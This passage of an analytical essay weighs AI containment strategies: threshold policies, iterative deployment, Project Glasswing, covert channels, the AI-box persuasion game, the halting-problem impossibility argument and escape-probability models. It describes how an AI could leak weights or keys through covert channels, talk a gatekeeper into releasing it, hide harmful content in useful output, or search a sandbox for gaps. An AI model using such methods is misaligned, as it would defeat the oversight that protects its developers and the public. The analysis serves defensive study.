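|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Required measures before training passes the threshold | Required measures for the model's safety level |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Security at High; further safeguards at Critical, including when forecast | Risk reduced to Medium or lower |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Security at High; full safeguards at Critical | Full safeguards at High |
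| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Safeguards before a critical level | Internal approval of a safety case |
| EU code of practice | Depends on the signatory's tiers | Depends on the signatory's tiers |

Karnofsky never expected voluntary policies to be enough, and he wanted regulators to turn the ones that worked into law. California's Senate Bill 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but developers still choose the thresholds.

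### How early the warning has to come

Whether a safeguard is ready in time depends on four quantities. Suppose a developer tests its models every *T* months and needs a lead time of *L* months to design, build and test a safeguard. It starts preparing when a model comes within a distance *M* of the dangerous capability, and models improve at a rate *r* per month. In the worst case, a model enters the margin just after a test. The developer finds out *T* months later and finishes the safeguard *L* months after that. Meanwhile the models need *M*/*r* months to cross the margin. So preparation is certain to start early enough only if

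*M*/*r* ≥ *T* + *L*.

If the margin is worth six months of progress, tests run every three months and a safeguard takes three months to prepare, the developer needs the full six months. If the rate of progress doubles, models cross the same margin in three months and the safeguard is ready three months late.

More frequent testing has limited benefit. With monthly tests, the developer still needs four months and has three. Even continuous testing would be only just enough, because the lead time alone takes up all three months. The developer could instead double the margin, so that preparation starts at a lower level of capability, but it would then pay for safeguards sooner and lose part of the saving that made the rule attractive. If progress is fast enough and lead times are long enough, the developer has to prepare so early that the rule begins to resemble building the barriers in advance.

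The lead time in this example may be too short. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its rules) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, ahead of its target date but seven and a half months after setting the goal. This was only a method for testing a safeguard that already existed. A company in an emergency might move faster, but at Anthropic's pace a developer that tested every three months would need a margin worth ten and a half months of progress.

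Errors in testing also use up the margin. If the evaluations understate a model's ability by the equivalent of one month's progress, the original example fails even if progress doesn't speed up.

A developer that is willing to halt can manage with a much smaller margin, because its own models stop improving while it builds the safeguard. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on such a commitment to pause. If effective compute grew, say, tenfold a year, a sixfold margin would last about nine months, and the fourfold gap between tests would take up about seven of them. The remaining two months might be enough to run the tests, but probably not to build a missing safeguard as well. Pausing would provide the extra time. A company that drops this commitment needs a wider margin or a shorter lead time to get the same protection.

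### Thresholds written in hindsight, and tests that are dangerous themselves

One objection is that people get used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them. The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule written in 2020 under which developers would pause if AI seemed deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause now, as if they had committed to the rule.

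This isn't quite fair to the rule, since nobody signed that commitment, and triggers are easy to choose in hindsight. Some behaviour that sounded alarming in 2020 may also have turned out less dangerous than people expected, particularly in weak models. Still, the post points to a real weakness in policies that companies can revise. When a developer raises a threshold that its next model is about to cross, it may be correcting a badly chosen number or avoiding an expensive halt, and outsiders will have trouble telling which.

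Hacking ability raises a more serious difficulty for containment. A model can answer a quiz about pathogens without harming anyone, but to find out whether it can break into well-defended systems, testers have to let it try, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The barrier therefore has to hold before anyone knows that the model has crossed the threshold that requires it. The developer can use forecasts and canary evaluations to guess how capable the model will be, but it still has to build the test environment to contain the strongest model it might plausibly be testing. This is close to what advocates of complete containment want, but it applies only to the test environment.

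## The case for partial containment that improves with use

Threshold policies depend on tests, and testers mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Some developers and researchers therefore think it is a mistake to wait for complete barriers. They would put a system with decent barriers into limited use, watch what goes wrong and fix it. They also argue that an incomplete barrier prevents much of the harm, and that the defences of likely victims matter more than any barrier around a model.

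### Learning from release

OpenAI releases its systems in steps and uses what it learns from each release to protect the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an early language model. The company had worried a great deal about political influence campaigns, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

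One argument for partial containment is that wide use exposes faults too rare for testers to find reliably. Suppose a classifier wrongly lets through one dangerous request in a million. Testers who try 10,000 such requests have about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If users send ten million, it will appear about ten times, and the developer needs to catch only one case to start fixing it.

Real use also differs from testing in ways that more of the same testing won't reveal. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a sepsis prediction tool built by the health software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

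OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people time to adjust their habits and laws. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most work.) Keeping everything in the laboratory until the barriers are perfect would expose the public to a very strong system all at once.

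The case for partial containment depends on progress being gradual enough for lessons to carry over from one system to the next. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once expected a sudden jump to AGI, and had therefore treated GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, with more caution than its abilities warranted. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, each helping to make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this point, saying that the only test that matters comes after all the safe ones.

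Iterative deployment also needs one barrier, the protection of the weights, to work from the start. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't monitor its use, ban a user, improve a classifier or withdraw the model. A company would lose the same controls over a stolen copy of its model, so it can't start with flawed protection of the weights and improve it later, as it can with a classifier.

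Altman also wrote in his essay that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, for instance because releases were helping malicious people too much. He gave no threshold there for making that change.

### The filters on the Windscale chimneys

A nuclear accident in Britain shows how much a late and imperfect barrier can help. In the late 1940s the government began building two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland, to make plutonium for bombs. Fans blew air through each core and up a chimney about 120 metres tall, so any radioactive dust from damaged fuel would go out into the countryside.

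The physicist John Cockcroft, head of the country's atomic research establishment, insisted on filters after construction was well advanced, so engineers had to put them at the top of the chimneys. This was expensive and awkward, and people on the site called the filters Cockcroft's Follies. In October 1957, fuel in one of the reactors caught fire.

The filters caught about 95% of the radioactive dust, according to the rough estimate people usually quote. If that is right, twenty times as much dust would have escaped without them. But much of the radioactive iodine was vapour, which went through the filters, landed on grass and got into cows' milk. The authorities then banned the sale of milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres. Later estimates of the number of cancers from the accident are as high as about 240.

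The filters were well worth having even though they had a gap. The milk ban, which was not part of the reactor's design, covered part of that gap. But this is a favorable case for partial barriers, because dust doesn't search for a way around a filter, and what got through did harm roughly in proportion to its amount. The example doesn't show whether a barrier with gaps would work as well against an agent that searches for them.

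### Defences outside the model

The milk ban is an example of resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk from AI. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick someone into giving up a password. A model can't distinguish a marketer from a thief when either asks for a persuasive email. But an email provider can check the sender and the link, and a browser can block the fake website. The best place to stop the attack is therefore often well away from the model.

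One objection to keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands is that it can leave everyone dependent on a handful of companies, so that one theft or one bad decision defeats the whole arrangement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) calls this approach brittle and recommends spreading defences widely instead. It also discusses governments' reluctance so far to invest in resilience, which is a difficulty for its own position.

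*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more exactly, as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Containment reduces the spread itself. Bernardi and colleagues present the two as complements, but they expect control over spread to become less practical as the number of developers grows.

This case doesn't assume that AI is weak. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and the researcher Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and they regard societal resilience as the most neglected defence. Slow change both supports and weakens their case. It delays some dangerous uses of AI, since a cautious hospital or power company won't quickly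 give AI control of its systems. But the same organisation may take years to replace a vulnerable computer system, while criminals can adopt new tools without waiting for procurement approval.

### Time for defenders

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, combines containment and resilience in one plan. She starts by noting that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

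A government can watch the frontier by concentrating on a few huge computing centres, but to keep terrorists from ever getting a certain hacking ability, it has to monitor more and more people with less and less effect. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion.

She would use the delay instead. An adaptation buffer is the limited time between when people learn what a frontier model can do and when bad actors can do it too. During the buffer, defenders could teach power and water companies about the coming attacks, build the newest models into security software, and plan for recovery. For biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and prepare to produce vaccines faster.

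Developers can extend a buffer by keeping a new model private for longer, and testers can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. In this plan, a barrier can be temporary and have gaps, as long as it holds for longer than the defenders need.

This is better than waiting for failures. Defenders can learn from a dangerous model while it is in friendly hands, before an attacker has it, so their first lesson doesn't have to be a disaster. But Toner thinks our chances are poor if progress is very fast and several threats arrive within a few years. She also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

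### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to secure their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

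The model had already found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers fixed both.

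Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October the company moved to three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for.

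Fixing flaws went much less well in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, the full set would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75.

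In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, which explains some of the secrecy. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90 days for fixing a reported flaw had not run out in most cases, and that it was probably missing some unannounced fixes. But it agreed that there were too few people to check and repair code, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

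A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Even if all 75 fixes came in the six and a half weeks after the launch, that is fewer than 12 a week. At that pace, 3,900 flaws would take more than six years. Working ten times as fast, the maintainers would still need almost eight months. And the pace doesn't seem to have risen much, because the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes among 26,153 findings about five months into the project. (Many of those findings were minor or unconfirmed, so the proportion looks worse than it is.)

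Companies that repaired their own code were far quicker. Customers of an Anthropic security product used a weaker, publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders therefore needed more than early access to the strongest model. For much open-source software, funding maintainers might have improved safety more than another month of secrecy would have.

### How long the head start lasted

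The answer depends on which rival model one counts. On 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing began, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

AISI's tests included The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 initially completed it in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). In later AISI tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, so the match was only approximate.

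GPT-5.5 still ran on OpenAI's servers, with safeguards, so a model that anyone could download would end the buffer more completely. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, but the first serious open-weight candidates came sooner.

| Model | First availability | Time after Glasswing began | Evidence on hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General release by 30 April, with safeguards | About 3 weeks | Comparable to Mythos Preview in AISI's early tests |
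| Kimi K3 | Open weights due by 27 July | About 16 weeks | Completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights due in late August | About 20 weeks | Working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was weaker than the strongest models at writing exploits. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

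GLM-5.3 came much closer. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The comparison in the table also comes from Anthropic's tests, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest, but the US standards institute NIST also placed GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems.

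Five months fits the general pattern. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Organisations that used the time gained a lasting benefit, since the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed will stay fixed whatever anyone releases later. For them, Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) goes too far in concluding that restricting access no longer matters much. But a water company that joined in June had a buffer of less than three months, and most of the world's organisations benefited only from the fixes that their suppliers shipped and they installed.

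### Failures have to be noticed and survivable

Learning from failure works only if somebody notices the failure and enough is left afterwards to repair. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what users ask and what agents do. But when an attacker runs a downloaded or stolen copy, the developer sees nothing, and the victim may see only an ordinary break-in. Agents can also go unnoticed inside a developer's own systems, and the sandbox escapes of 2026 give some idea of how long.

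The operators at Windscale had temperature sensors in the core, but not in the places that became hottest during the procedure that led to the fire. They thought the core was cooling too early and heated it again. A record of past use can mislead in the same way if the instruments are in the wrong places, because it will look the same whether there were no faults or the instruments missed them.

Whether a failure is survivable depends on the hazard. Software failures have so far been recoverable, since developers can fix a flaw and restore a machine from a backup. The first large test of this came in October 2026, with a rush of disclosures of critical flaws that people online named Black October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes overstretched security teams and a major incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Nathan Lambert, who writes about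 open models, takes the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working, and expects the flood of flaws to take a long time to level off. That seems a fair reading of one bad month, but it doesn't rule out a worse one later.

Early failures are harder to recover from in biology. No patch can be sent to people who have already caught an engineered virus, and a first attack could kill very many of them before anyone learned from it. Stockpiles and faster vaccines would let a society survive more attacks, but only if they are in place beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies in full to an AI system able to take over.

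Even for hacking, the protections defenders need keep changing. In May Anthropic advised organisations to harden their networks' default settings and tighten their login checks. By December two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated network with many such protections, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no security staff were watching the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that a model could evade a capable security team. But it still told organisations, many of which had not finished installing the fixes from the spring, to reconsider their risk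 assessments.

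## The case that no containment can be complete

A developer whose barrier had no gaps would not need to learn from failures. Some computer scientists and philosophers think nobody can build such a barrier, at least around a system that is both very capable and useful. They give three arguments, which concern the signals a program can send through shared hardware, the people who read a system's answers, and a theorem about what computers can work out. The third comes with a mathematical proof, but it is probably the weakest of the three as an argument about barriers.

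### Signals through shared hardware

In the early 1970s, many customers shared one large computer. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer, such as a firm using rented payroll software, who runs someone else's program on private data. The program has to read the data, but the program's owner shouldn't learn any of it. The confinement problem is to stop a running program from passing information to anyone except the customer who called it.

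A confined program can leak data in obvious ways, by saving it in a file for the program's owner or sending a message, and an operating system can block both. Other leaks use features that nobody built for communication. Suppose the operating system won't open a file that another program is already using. The confined program can hold a file open to send a 1 and leave it closed to send a 0. A cooperating program on the same machine tries to open the file and reads an error as a 1 and success as a 0. Two more files work as clocks, signaling when each program is ready for the next bit.

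A program can also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which slows the machine in a pattern that the accomplice can time. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that isn't intended to carry information. Security researchers now use the term for the file trick as well. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives an odder example in IAI's *The AI containment problem*, in which an AI sends Morse code by controlling a processor's cooling fan.

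Background noise on the machine doesn't prevent a program from leaking information. Lampson pointed out that if the program has any effect on the machine, however small, a suitable code will get the message through reliably, though it may take a long time.

Total isolation would work, because a confined program that never calls any other program can't leak. But reading a disk or sharing a processor already involves the operating system, so Lampson rejected this rule as impractical. He suggested that the customer decide in advance what load the program may put on the machine. The operating system would then make the actual load match by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Two years later, Steven Lipner found that closing covert channels would take unreasonable resources, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson had already offered a less demanding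 alternative, which was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

How much a rate limit helps depends on how much data the system has to send. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need about 2,500 years to send out its weights over a covert channel that carries 100 bits a second. It could send a 256-bit encryption key in less than three seconds, and an accomplice who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only that key to decrypt them.

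Every channel has a maximum rate that no encoding can exceed, so greater intelligence doesn't get around a rate limit, though it may help a system find a channel that the designer missed. Lampson believed that a trustworthy operating system was possible, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His own list contained only the channels he could think of. The difficulty of identifying every channel is the main support for the impossibility claim, and it concerns leaks of information. A covert channel also needs a recipient, so an agent with no accomplice gains nothing by sending Morse code with a fan, and it can't use the fan to break into a server.

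### The people who read the answers

Even containment with no leaks has to let some output through, because people want to use what the system produces. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, concluded that an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. People ask it questions so that they can act on the answers, and someone who follows a long answer, such as the design of a drug or the code for a program, may be carrying out a plan they don't understand.

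A developer can make this channel narrower. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions Yampolskiy's idea of allowing only yes-or-no questions. That makes persuasion much harder, because the system can't write sentences. But twenty answers can still pick out one of about a million possibilities, and the people asking will act on the one it picks. Narrowing the channel also makes the system less useful, and at the extreme, a machine sealed in a metal cage with no communication is safe but useless.

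Testers face the same difficulty before anyone uses the system. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2016) point out that testing a new system is sensible but may itself be unsafe if the system is at least as intelligent as a human. The testers have to read its output, which gives the system a chance to persuade them to do something dangerous.

Many people reply that the operator can refuse to let the AI out. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this reply with a game called the AI-box experiment. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. They talk by private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may use any argument, or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie and manipulate but can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. If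 the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum.

Yudkowsky played the AI in March 2002 for $10 and in July for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games, with people who offered stakes of up to thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two.

Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the result, and no transcripts were published. He wanted to stop readers from reading the winning argument and deciding it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also means nobody can check whether the argument would work on a trained operator, or whether it depended on the players' shared beliefs about AI. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Others have played since, including Tuxedage, who reported a win on each side of the game in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment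 again! (And won—Twice!)* and then rewrote the rules after finding the originals inadequate.

Five games are too few to show how often a gatekeeper would give in. But they are evidence against the claim that nobody could be persuaded, since the first two gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine it happening to them, and the player who persuaded them was only human. Operators in a real laboratory might be harder to persuade, because they would have far more to lose than $10 and a company could require several people to approve a release (Yudkowsky listed committees as a variant to try). But a real AI wouldn't have to win an argument about its freedom. It could hand over a useful blueprint with something hidden in it, which the rules don't count as a win.

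Companies have needed little persuasion to connect models to their code and chat systems, because they want the work done. This makes the argument from people the strongest of the three. It requires only that a useful system affects somebody who can't fully check its work, not that the system is superhumanly persuasive.

### A perfect test for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues base their argument on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single method can answer this correctly for every program. To see why, suppose that a program called Halt could. Someone could then write a second program that uses Halt to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if Halt predicts that it will stop and stopping if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction would be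 wrong, so Halt cannot be correct for every program.

The proof about harm turns a perfect test for harm into a perfect test for halting:

1. Suppose that someone has written a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*). For any program *R* and input *D*, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, carries out a procedure that is certain to harm people.
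3. Running *T* does no harm by itself, so HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops and is harmless if *T* runs forever.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker reports harm, *T* stops. If it reports no harm, *T* never stops.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one harmful operation is available to it. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible checker. Iyad Rahwan, one of the team, explained in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able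 to control superintelligent machines* that the checker might never finish, and nobody watching could tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program, and a developer needs one that is right about the programs it lets through. A crude checker could refuse any program whose code contains the harmful procedure. It would reject HaltHarm even when *T* runs forever and no harm would follow, but that mistake is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", and all of those errors could be false alarms without contradicting the proof. The checker would again be less useful, however, because one that never approves a harmful program may refuse a great many harmless ones.

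The proof also concerns arbitrary programs, whereas a developer is working with a particular one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though they have no general method for settling every mathematical statement.

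One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most marks on a blank tape before stopping, among machines of its size, and no general method can identify one for every size. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* used this to suggest how hard containment would be. For machines with five working states, the best candidate then known wrote 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online group of volunteers produced a computer-checked proof that this candidate was the winner, though the general problem remains undecidable.

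CSER also suggests designing an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less convincing for agents, since much of their value comes from writing and running new code. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but too complicated for anyone to predict.

The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A closed machine with *N* bits of memory has at most 2^*N* possible states. If it is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so in principle there is a test for halting. But one kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states, far too many for anyone to run the test that way. A time limit is far more useful, because an operator who shuts every program down after an hour doesn't need to know whether it would have stopped by itself.

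A barrier works in much the same way, by limiting what a program can do without predicting what it will try. HaltHarm can do harm only by calling the harmful procedure, so without that procedure it is harmless whether or not *T* stops. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues even relies on a perfect barrier at one point, where it claims that *T* can't hurt anyone because it is isolated from the outside world. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to real agents by assuming that the model may request any action and proving that the software around it carries out only permitted ones.

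This doesn't make containment complete, because somebody still has to decide which actions to permit. Printing an answer on a screen, which is what an Oracle does, looks harmless. But at that point the difficulty comes from people and unlisted channels, and computability theory adds little to it.

### Trusting the system's values, or not building it

People who accept that containment can't be complete disagree about what to do next. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a stricter confinement protocol that might delay the harm, and held that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) called proposals to limit harm by constraining an AI's behaviour misguided and wanted engineers to build systems around what humans value. Yampolskiy (2022) later argued in a long survey that advanced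 AI cannot be fully controlled by any means. Yudkowsky proposes that people stop building stronger systems.

The halting argument applies to values just as much as to barriers, so it gives no reason to rely on the system's values instead. If no method can tell whether an arbitrary program will do harm, no method can tell whether an arbitrary program has values that will keep it from doing harm. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes a related problem for a self-improving AI that acts only when it can prove that the results will be good, and that sets out to design a stronger successor. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't in general prove that its own reasoning is sound, so the AI can't simply certify a successor that reasons as it does but more powerfully. Developers who rely on values would have to fall back on testing and partial evidence, as they do with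 barriers.

The developer would also need somewhere to test the system's values. Babcock and colleagues (2017) offer guidelines for container software that lets researchers study a system while keeping some protection against leaks, persuasion and hacking. Such a container only has to hold for the length of the test, which is much easier than holding forever. But the developer can't give up barriers until the values have been shown to be good.

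Haider accepts all the impossibility arguments and still recommends imperfect containment, with resources going to detecting and limiting bad behaviour. These positions are consistent because Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and guaranteeing its compliance in every possible situation. Nobody has that kind of control over a dog or a large piece of ordinary software. The 2016 version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper points out that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that they are safe, and that for practical purposes they are right to be confident. The paper concedes that it is not obvious whether that confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

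The conclusion that nobody should build such a system therefore also depends on the premise that the remaining gaps are likely to cause a disaster. This is plausible for a system that could take over once it got out, since one missed channel or one persuaded operator might be enough. It is much less plausible for escapes like the one from OpenAI's tests in July 2026, from which the company recovered.

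## Whether a barrier with gaps still protects

A barrier with gaps protects better against a hazard that moves at random, which will mostly hit the parts that work, than against an agent that keeps trying, which will eventually find a gap. Extra barriers add a lot of protection if they fail for unrelated reasons, but very little if one cause can defeat them all.

### Coverage against accidents and against search

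Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely paths out of a sandbox and the developer has blocked 999 of them. A program that goes wrong by accident takes a path more or less at random, so it gets out one time in 1,000. If the developer had blocked 990, it would get out ten times as often. The harm from accidents is therefore roughly proportional to the share of paths left open, so closing any gap helps.

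An agent that searches doesn't stop after one path. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. A developer that runs many agents in parallel can reach that many attempts quickly.

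An agent that remembers which paths it has tried, and doesn't repeat them, does better still. If only one of the 1,000 paths is open, it is certain to find it eventually, after about 500 tries on average. With ten open paths, it would need about 91 tries on average to find one. Closing nine of the ten gaps therefore cuts accidental escapes to a tenth but makes the search only about five and a half times longer.

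The formula assumes that attempts are independent, as when a classifier occasionally misreads a request. But a wrong network setting is either there on every attempt or not there at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the barrier has a flaw the agent could find, and that each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The first attempt again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. After 1,000 attempts the chance of escape is about 43%, and it never passes 50%, because half the time there is no flaw to find. If all 1,000 attempts failed, the estimated chance of a flaw would fall from 50% to about 12%, but that estimate would apply only to agents of similar skill.

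Searching takes time, and failed attempts can give the agent away. If each attempt still succeeds with probability *p* = 1/1,000, and each failure has a chance *a* of raising an alarm that permanently ends the search, the agent escapes with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*). That is about 9% if one failure in 100 raises the alarm, and about 1% if one in ten does. A barrier with a permanent gap can therefore protect quite well, provided that staff respond to the alarm and don't simply restart the agent, which would let the search continue.

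The size of a leak doesn't always determine the size of the harm. At Windscale, the damage depended roughly on how much dust escaped. But model weights can be copied and living microbes can reproduce, so one copy or one organism may be enough to cause serious harm.

### The open hatch of Apollo 11

Before it sent anyone to the Moon, NASA had to plan for a hazard that could multiply. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote chance that astronauts would bring back deadly organisms. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) describes how Congress came to authorise a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to quarantine the crew, their spacecraft and the Moon rocks.

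Builders finished the laboratory in 1968, according to NASA, but it was barely ready for the first landing. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, an official NASA history copied on Apollo Explorer, records that a review that December listed 72 changes NASA had to make before using the laboratory. It was still far from ready the following spring, but it was in use when the astronauts arrived in July 1969.

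The larger gap came after splashdown in the Pacific, when the capsule had to let in fresh air and the crew had to get out before anyone could put them behind a biological barrier. James Goddard, who ran what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, raised this problem years before the flight. Carter reports that the engineers said hoisting a sealed capsule onto a ship would put the crew's lives at risk. The astronaut Gus Grissom had already nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank.

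Health officials also wanted a filter on the ventilation valve. NASA's engineers replied that it would restrict the airflow too much and be dangerous to attach in a rough sea. In April 1969 David Sencer, who chaired the government's committee on contamination from space, wrote to the head of NASA that if organisms escaped during recovery, the rest of the quarantine would be useless. Apollo Explorer records that his committee had considered recommending a delay. The committee instead asked for filtration on later missions, and on the first one only if that wouldn't delay the launch.

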